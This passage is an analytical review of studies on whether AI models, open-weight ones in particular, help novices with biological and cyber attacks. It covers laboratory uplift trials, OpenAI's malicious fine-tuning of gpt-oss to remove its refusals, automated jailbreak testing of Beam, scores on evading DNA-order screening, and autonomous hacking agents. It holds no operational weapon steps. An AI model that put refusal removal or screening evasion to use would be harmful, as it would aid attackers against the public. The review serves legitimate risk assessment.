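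The second attempts are harder to interpret. The researchers report that three of the five people in the internet group had succeeded by the end, but the successes they describe add up to two. Four of the five people in the model group succeeded. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group relied only on its assigned tools. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than its success counts. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The version in the main study did not have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

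Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They knew what they had to achieve but had no protocol, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

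The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues blocked every other model, so no participant used an open-weight model.

The trial had five tasks, all using materials chosen for safety. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core sequence that modelled making a virus from its genetic code. The main outcome was success in all three. Staff tested each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from.

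| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to succeed, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much the models would help.

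The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant by the usual test. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several tasks, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for five. They also found that the group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the four tasks after the first, and for 21 of those stages, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage.

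After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance would multiply the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do in the laboratory. The models may still have helped somewhat, and a success rate 1.5 times as high would be valuable to an attacker.

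### Why the gains shrank at the bench

The difference between Zhang and colleagues' results and Hong and colleagues' more likely comes from the tasks than from the technology, since the two studies used many of the same models. A model can do most of a written task itself, but in a laboratory a person still has to keep cells alive by hand. Four-fifths of Zhang and colleagues' participants with models asked them for direct answers to key questions, and on most of the tests the models scored higher when they worked alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the models scored 60.5% alone, while beginners using them scored 42.2%. A test like this largely measures how much of the model's knowledge participants get into their answers.

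Mistakes also do more damage in the laboratory than in a written test. A wrong answer loses the marks for one question, but a wrong choice of material can ruin days of work, and beginners are unlikely to spot the error. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Participants using them first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. The main outcome required success in all three core tasks, so participants who failed to assemble the DNA could not achieve it, even if they did better at growing cells.

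The internet alone was also more useful to beginners in the laboratory than for answering virology questions. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI, whereas beginners restricted to the internet got only about one virology question in twenty right. Both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

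The way people used the models may explain some of the shortfall. Four in ten of the people with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. More practice might still help, particularly if people learned when to distrust an answer. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models, interfaces and users are likely to improve.

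Gains in trials done on paper have certainly grown since GPT-4. Better models probably explain part of the difference between the small gains OpenAI found and the large ones Zhang and colleagues found, but the tasks and scoring were too different to say how much. Gains in laboratory trials could grow in the same way, and two trials with models from 2025 or earlier cannot rule that out.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

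Zhang and colleagues describe expertise and tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice) as one of the most important historical obstacles to biological weapons, citing Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014).

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND also published, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have exaggerated this obstacle. They point to people without formal expertise who carried out difficult technical work, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They also note that scientists have described in considerable detail how to construct pathogens. From such material they derive "elements of success", the steps in developing a weapon that a language model can describe in words.

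Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024: the closed ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They report that all three could accurately guide a user through the recovery of live poliovirus. This matters for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw Llama 3.1. They support better tests of what models can do, but acknowledge that these may already be too late to make much difference.

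No beginner followed the models' guidance in a laboratory, and no comparison group used only the internet. The finding therefore doesn't show how much the models add to what people can already do with the internet, a weakness that Kapoor and colleagues identified in earlier work. The historical cases provide little evidence of an amateur's odds of success, because amateurs who succeed become well known while those who tried and gave up mostly leave no record. Making explosives also requires different skills from keeping cells free of contamination.

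Hong and colleagues' trial offers some support to both sides. Most participants managed to grow cells without any human guidance. The researchers had expected this to be hard for beginners, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. The result suggests that Brent and McKelvey are right that at least some supposedly tacit skills can be learned from text and video. But 42 of the 76 people with only the internet also succeeded, so the task may be easier than experts thought even without AI.

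Brent and McKelvey's argument is persuasive for tacit knowledge that a colleague could pass on as advice, which the Virology Capabilities Test was designed to measure. The laboratory trials give more reason to doubt it for manual and visual skills, which a person has to practise wherever the advice comes from. However, eight weeks is not long compared with the time a determined attacker might spend.

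Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the techniques and did not ask participants to carry out the steps as one continuous project. Their results therefore cannot show how many beginners could complete the whole process, with or without AI. The results also do not apply to trained biologists.

### The missing trial of an open model

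None of these studies combined an open-weight model with an internet-only control group, as far as their descriptions show.

| Study | Models that participants used | Open-weight model? | Internet-only control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama 2, standard and altered | Yes | No |
| RAND | Two unnamed models | Not disclosed | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | Yes |
| Los Alamos pilot | ChatGPT o1 | No | Yes |
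| Zhang and colleagues | Several closed models and some others | Unclear | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | No | Yes |

No independent trial from 2026 appears to have compared a group given an open-weight model with its safeguards removed to a group given only the internet. Developers have done some testing of their own open-weight models with human participants, including Meta's weapons trial of Llama 3 and Reflection's trial of Beam. Anyone who wants independent evidence has to extrapolate from closed models to open ones of similar ability.

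The gap matters for policy as well. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to work out common limits for dangerous capabilities across AI companies. Their method estimates the extra harm that AI causes and then adjusts it for the way a developer releases the model:

harm under a given form of release = exposure factor × harm when the model is a public service

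The exposure factor is 1 for a public service and can be higher for open weights. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to set any numerical limit. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would help to supply the missing figures if it compared a group using a closed service with a group using an open-weight model without safeguards. It would need many more than 153 people if only about one in seventeen completed the main sequence, as in 2025.

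## Developers' tests of their own open models before release

Meta made the comparison missing from those trials, an open-weight model against the internet alone, when it tested Llama 3. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it described giving pairs of people six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with search and other tools. The pairs with Llama 3 did not do significantly better, and Meta judged that releasing the model carried a low risk of helping such attacks. It published no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the trial might have missed. (Meta ran a separate trial on hacking.)

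Wallace and colleagues criticized developers for testing open-weight models only as released. So before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and did what they call malicious fine-tuning, applying OpenAI's own training methods to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

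They first removed the model's refusals by training it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell close to zero, and its score on a general science test held up. This step alone greatly raised its score on one biology test, where the released model had scored zero because it declined to answer.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to research its answers with a web browser and gave it extra practice on specialist questions. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model plant errors in published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a browser and the usual security software, but blocked websites that carried the solutions.

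OpenAI then ran four main biology tests. One has long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge. In ProtocolQA, the model has to identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with 52 procedures that scientists wrote out from their own work and that are not online. The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that had its refusals removed, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

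| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Significantly above all three |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points above a version of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less reliable than o3 overall. In the card's comparison with scientists who hold doctorates, all the models scored in the top fifth on tacit knowledge, but none reached the median scientist's 42% on ProtocolQA.

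Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing it.

### Which way the comparison leans

OpenAI applied the malicious fine-tuning only to gpt-oss, and on its own tests it gave a browser to gpt-oss but not to the three open-weight rivals. An attacker could have improved the rivals in the same ways, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much capability gpt-oss added beyond theirs, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. In a more equal comparison, which used the released gpt-oss without a browser, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near its level on most evaluations.

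The same bias makes the study a poor measure of how dangerous open-weight models had already become. If fine-tuning would have made Kimi K2 considerably more capable in biology, the study could not have shown it.

Wallace and colleagues may also have failed to bring out gpt-oss's full capability. They list several reasons, including a fairly small set of training examples and simple software tools. They also did not put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Doing so might not have helped much, because OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without the same filtering, did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests. Still, any capability they missed would weaken their claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3.

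When OpenAI began this work, its main open-weight comparator was DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and the model card cites their performance as evidence that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. If OpenAI had made its decision before those two models came out, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

TroubleshootingBench is the strongest evidence against the conclusion. Even before malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models, and its questions are closer than most to the hands-on problems that stop beginners in a laboratory. But no model reached 36.4%, OpenAI's threshold for strong expert performance. "A small amount" seems a fair description of the biology results as a whole, although someone who thinks troubleshooting is the main obstacle could reasonably call the addition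 larger.

In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model card puts the result three percentage points below o3's. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

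OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges. No model completed any of them without help, so the results can't be used to rank the models, but they are evidence that none could carry out a long attack alone. Repeated attempts would help an attacker on shorter tasks. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

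The study compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with that of o3, a leading closed model at the time. It supports the claim that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than o3, but it did not measure what gpt-oss added to the open-weight models that attackers could already download. OpenAI's argument based on comparison with existing open-weight models therefore has supporting evidence only in biology.

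### METR's review of the method

In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of OpenAI's method. The other two outside reviewers were SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. For its review, METR read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. It also questioned OpenAI's researchers. It did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

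METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI would consider only changes that it could make within 14 business days. Some of the recommendations clearly improved the study. On METR's advice, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, then ran every model again. The correction mattered because o3 had already passed the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests then in use, which left ProtocolQA as the main sign that o3 remained below OpenAI's threshold for dangerous capability. METR's advice also led to the practice at finding planted errors.

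METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the other. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the outside reviewers, and it acted on 11 of them. It declined, for example, to use more elaborate software around the model in every test. OpenAI expected little further gain from doing so. Its partial experiments in cybersecurity support that expectation but are weaker evidence about biology.

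OpenAI only partly followed one urgent recommendation, which concerned its threshold for "High" biological capability. OpenAI treats a model as having this capability if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would have without it. METR asked what results would count as reaching that level. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

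Readers can check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they must rely on OpenAI's judgment that it was below the High capability threshold. The distinction mattered in practice by then because OpenAI had treated its closed ChatGPT agent as High only weeks earlier. No beginners took part in the gpt-oss tests, so OpenAI had to infer from benchmark scores how much the model would help them.

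The review also left out some routes to harm. METR was not asked whether gpt-oss would become dangerous if, for example, a biology company retrained it extensively for its own purposes and then published the new model. An attacker could download it without having the money or skill that OpenAI had assumed.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says these terms did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier, confidential draft of the paper. METR still found real faults, but a reviewer working under such terms can publish them only if the developer agrees.

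### Reflection's trial of Beam

Before releasing Beam in November 2026, Reflection recruited participants with no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Reflection excluded another participant who did not finish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not mention random assignment, but Reflection did conceal which model each person was using.

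Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which Gopal and colleagues had also chosen for their hackathon. They could use only their assigned model. No group worked with only the internet, and nobody did any laboratory work.

An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages. The designers left out several important indicators so that the marking scheme would not reveal dangerous information. A plan could therefore score well and still lack something essential.

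| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. The whole difference between the models comes from three people, and having two non-zero scores in one group and one in the other could easily happen by chance.

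Reflection accepts that the result is not statistically significant and treated the trial as only one part of its assessment, but it still concluded that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group. If people with only a search engine would all have scored zero, Kimi K3 may have given one participant a great deal of help. If they would have averaged 20, both models were worse than a search engine.

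In Reflection's favour, 17 of the 20 participants scored nothing, which is reasonable evidence that most people without scientific training will not get far in five hours with either model alone. But a real attacker would also have the internet and more time. And if the danger comes from the rare beginner who does unusually well, the average beginner is the wrong person to worry about. One participant with no science background scored 56. This may be the most important result in the trial, but Reflection had no way to find out whether it was due to luck, prior knowledge or the model.

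Beam's low scores may also be partly due to its refusals. On a SecureBio test of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If Beam refused its participants' requests more often, their plans would be worse regardless of how much biology the model knew. An attacker could remove those refusals after release, but the safety chapter of Reflection's report doesn't describe a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning.

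The trial slightly supports a narrower claim, that Beam adds little for people who can already use Kimi K3. But with ten people in each group, it could have detected only a very large advantage for Beam. Reflection drew its conclusion about Beam compared with a search engine, which the trial did not test. Adding ten participants with a search engine would have let Reflection attempt that comparison, though the sample would still have been small.

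### Beam's rank among open models

Reflection also ran Beam and 12 other open-weight models through a set of biology tests. In the last two tests in the table, the model uses software tools to carry out tasks involved in preparing DNA orders.

| Biology test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
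| World-Class Biology (advanced research problems) | 37.9% | 8th | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | Joint 3rd | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 1st | Beam, 61.0% |
| Dividing a DNA sequence into fragments | 82.1% | 11th | Three models, 100% |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | 27.9% | 11th | Kimi K3, 46.2% |

Beam is well behind Kimi K3 in general capability, but it scored slightly higher on both tests of practical work with viruses and other pathogens. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model with a modest overall score is also modest in dangerous subjects. Beam's first place was effectively a tie, since it led GLM-5.2 by only 0.3 percentage points. On evading DNA checks, Beam rose from 11th to fifth when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each task, which is relevant because an attacker can make several attempts.

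Beam scored 62.4% on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related chemistry knowledge, towards the lower end of scores that ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%.

Reflection tested Beam's hacking ability on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models. The two best models solved 31. Beam did worse than the leaders but better than every other Western open-weight model in the comparison. It solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges, most of which the other models generally solved, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. This pattern suggests that something other than skill lowered its score. Reflection had not adapted the software that ran the model to security work, and it acknowledges that better software could raise the score substantially.

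In a separate assessment by Irregular, Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at individual tasks, depending on the type of task, but completed none of the long scenarios that imitate a whole operation. Irregular judged that Beam, "in its tested form", did not materially change the threat from cyberattacks, but users can modify an open-weight model after its release.

Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risk as Limited, meaning that it made no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. The scores mostly support this rating, as Beam leads on one test, by a fraction of a point, and trails on the rest. But all 13 models scored at least 48.3% on the pathogen test, and SecureBio reports that 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Because the rating only compares a model with similar open-weight models, a model can be rated Limited and still outscore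 most specialists on a test about practical work with dangerous pathogens.

A large part of Reflection's other testing measured how well Beam resists misuse in its original form. Outside contractors spent 1,500 hours trying to draw harmful answers from it, and the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but in most of the others. This work is useful for businesses that want to offer Beam to the public, but much less useful for judging what someone could do by downloading the weights and retraining them.

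### Meta and Z AI decide what to publish

Meta had built its reputation in AI on open-weight models, but it did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) described the model as primarily an in-house tool for now. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated later that month, Meta said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help with the chemical or biological attacks described in its risk framework. It rated this risk "high", which would have made the weights hard to publish.

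Meta brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse, and by detecting and monitoring persistent misuse. The monitoring works only when Meta itself runs the model.

The same report shows that a developer's judgment of a model's risk can depend on the standard it chooses. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on steps likely to hold an attacker back. One of them scored 56.3 on the biological steps, ahead of Muse Spark's 50.0, and tied with it at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on the chemical steps, by 66.7 to 53.3. If Meta had judged Muse Spark only against existing open models, as OpenAI and Reflection had judged theirs, it would have seemed a small addition in biology and a larger one in chemistry. Metarated it high risk because it judged the model's absolute capability.

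On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. In its announcement, Meta said that the model had received additional safety training and had met the framework's thresholds for release. It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The announcement gives no risk scores and does not explain how Meta dealt with the loss of the monitoring it had relied on in April.

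There are several possible explanations. The open version may differ from the April model in ways that matter, and the renamed framework may have different thresholds. Meta may also have given more weight to what other open-weight models could already do. Additional refusal training would be the least convincing explanation. The most useful test would compare a version of the model that no longer refuses with the strongest open-weight models, also altered so that they no longer refuse.

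Meta appears to decide model by model whether to release weights, which makes the evidence behind each decision more important. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. The *Muse Glimmer 30B* card lists a separate rating for chemical and biological risk for Muse Glimmer, a much smaller open-weight model with 30 billion weights.

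Z AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities.

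A two-week delay like this can give defenders a short head start. Z AI reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and the software's owners would need time to fix them and distribute the fixes. It is less clear whether the delay improved safeguards. In Reflection's tests, GLM-5.3 refused or deflected 65.2% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 71.7% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On requests about biological weapons, the rate rose from 57.0% to 65.7%. Reflection is a competitor, and its tests may not cover what Z AI tried to fix. Z AI acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public.

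Z AI's model had hacking scores close to those of the best closed systems, so there may also have been no equally strong open-weight model for Z AI to cite as a comparison. If so, the high scores that help advertise the model to defenders are also evidence that its release adds to what attackers can do.

### Interest and access

These companies had a stake in the results, because a finding of serious added risk would have delayed or prevented the release of a model they wanted to publish. They also chose the tests and what to compare their models against, decided what counted as dangerous, and controlled much of what the public could see.

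The developers' conflict of interest is more evident in their conclusions than in their data, so their scores deserve more trust than the ratings based on them. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss had beaten its open-weight rivals on TroubleshootingBench, and Reflection reported both that Beam came first on the pathogen test and that a participant scored 56 with Kimi K3. Companies that wanted only favourable results could have left these out. Meta did give its own model a high risk rating, but OpenAI kept its threshold private, and Reflection drew a conclusion about uplift from a trial that had not measured uplift.

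Before release, only the developer has a model's weights, and it knows what went into the training data. Few outsiders could match the training methods and computing budget that OpenAI used against gpt-oss. A developer can also test models from rivals that have told the public less about them. Reflection's report includes risk-related scores for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max alongside those for Beam.

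Releasing the weights partly makes up for the developer's conflict of interest, because anyone with enough computing power can then repeat the tests. An independent group could now remove Beam's refusals and ask it the same virology questions, but if the group found a serious problem, Reflection could not take the model back. Outside checks therefore protect the public best before release, but at that stage they need the developer's permission.

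METR had little time and did not see the risk threshold, so it could strengthen the tests but could not say whether the model had passed. To improve such checks, it recommends that developers publish their risk thresholds and avoid changing them for each new model. Where new tests make that impractical, developers could give the thresholds to outside reviewers before testing begins. They could still choose lenient thresholds, but they would have to do so before knowing the results.

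## Cyberattacks: experiments with people and with autonomous models

Researchers have tested whether people get further into a practice system with a model's help, and whether models can attack practice systems on their own. In 2024, open-weight models added little by either measure. By 2026, people with chatbots still showed only small or uncertain gains, although the main recent trial used closed models. Open-weight models working alone, however, could sometimes complete a whole simulated attack, and one built working attacks on a current web browser.

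### Volunteers with Llama 3

Meta ran the human trial that used an open-weight model (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). It recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer had an hour to attack a practice machine with the help of search engines, then another hour to attack a different machine of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many stages of the attack people completed and timed each stage.

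With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more stages on average and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer stages and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished the whole exercise in either hour. Meta concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

The result is hard to interpret because everyone did the two exercises in the same order, with the model in the second hour. People could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would make the model seem more helpful than it was. Other problems could have hidden some of its benefit. Some volunteers had less time in the second hour because of meetings, and others let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could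 have detected only a large effect. It is reasonable evidence that Llama 3 did not greatly improve anyone's hacking in an hour, but a gain of 22% would be useful if it were real.

Meta also tested phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get a victim to install malware or give away secrets. Language models with invented profiles played the victims, and the model under test tried to win their trust over several messages. A judge model scored 250 conversations for each attacker, and four people graded a sample of ten without knowing which model had written each one. The human graders rated persuasiveness on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B, another open-weight model, 1.53. The judge model rated GPT-4 Turbo and the open-weight Qwen 2 significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B.

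According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 70B succeeded in 24% of its phishing attempts and the larger 405B version in 14%. Llama 3 70B also played the victim and the judge, so the test may have favoured text like its own. The results support Meta's view that Llama 3 added little to the models people could already use. They do not show how the models compare with an ordinary fraudster, because the test included no messages written by people.

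### RAND's trial across skill levels

The UK's AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level attempted three practice attacks, each a sequence of steps leading to a final goal. Half could use AI models and half could not. The models were all closed, and included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

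RAND generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing a whole attack at any skill level. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could show little difference between the groups. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among more technical participants. An 18-point gain is large, but the small groups make it uncertain. With 40 novices in each group, for example, a rise from 20% to 38% would still have missed the usual threshold for significance.

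Novices gained most from AI on the opening questions of each attack. RAND calls this "onboarding" and thinks AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Outside a trial, this could increase the number of people who attempt an attack. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, these figures would understate how much time it saved.

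Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. So refusals delayed about a fifth of everyone with AI. Someone using an equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed would have avoided this delay and might have gained somewhat more.

A few months later, RAND tested AI models instead of people on the same challenges (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The researchers used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, a product that lets a model run commands on a computer. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained almost no security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process stalled. However, one model saved time and money by using progress that another had already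 made on the same system.

The human participants had eight hours. They used the models as chatbots, so they had to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when it was wrong. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, does most of this itself. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges in 2025, so a novice who can install and run such an agent now gets nearly all of the ability to solve them from it. RAND acknowledges that installation may still deter some non-technical people.

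Claude Code is a closed product that anyone can buy, so this result does not show that openness is dangerous. Openness would matter mainly if an open-weight model could do the same work and Anthropic would catch and ban a real attacker who used Claude Code.

### Autonomous attacks in 2024

In 2024, Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could exploit some known software flaws by itself, while the open-weight models they tested could not. They withheld their prompts and test sets on ethical grounds, which made the result hard to check. Wan and colleagues cite an objection from another researcher, Rohlf, that GPT-4 may have only applied attacks that were already public. If so, it saved attackers some searching but did not give them anything new.

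In 85 test runs, Wan and colleagues at Meta had Llama 3 models attempt the stages of a ransomware attack on a practice machine with known flaws. The models were good at mapping the network, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed, and they showed no ability to carry out steps that required access to the machine. The researchers warned that they had used simple prompting and that a skilled attacker might get more out of the models.

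Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20% at exploiting flaws in very small programs written for the test. But Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that any AI system outperformed conventional tools and manual work on software of realistic size. That was a fair summary in 2024 but is now badly out of date. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

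### How far open-weight models trail

To estimate the four-to-seven-month lag, AISI's researchers matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had done about equally well and counted the months between the two releases. The lag depends on which of their two types of test is used.

The narrower test had 70 tasks in areas such as finding flaws, analysing compiled programs and breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each.

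The longer test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Equivalent closed model on the 70 tasks | Result on the 32-step range |
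|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

On the range, DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind, and the headline figure applies better to GLM-5.2 than to open-weight models in general. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the task results because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

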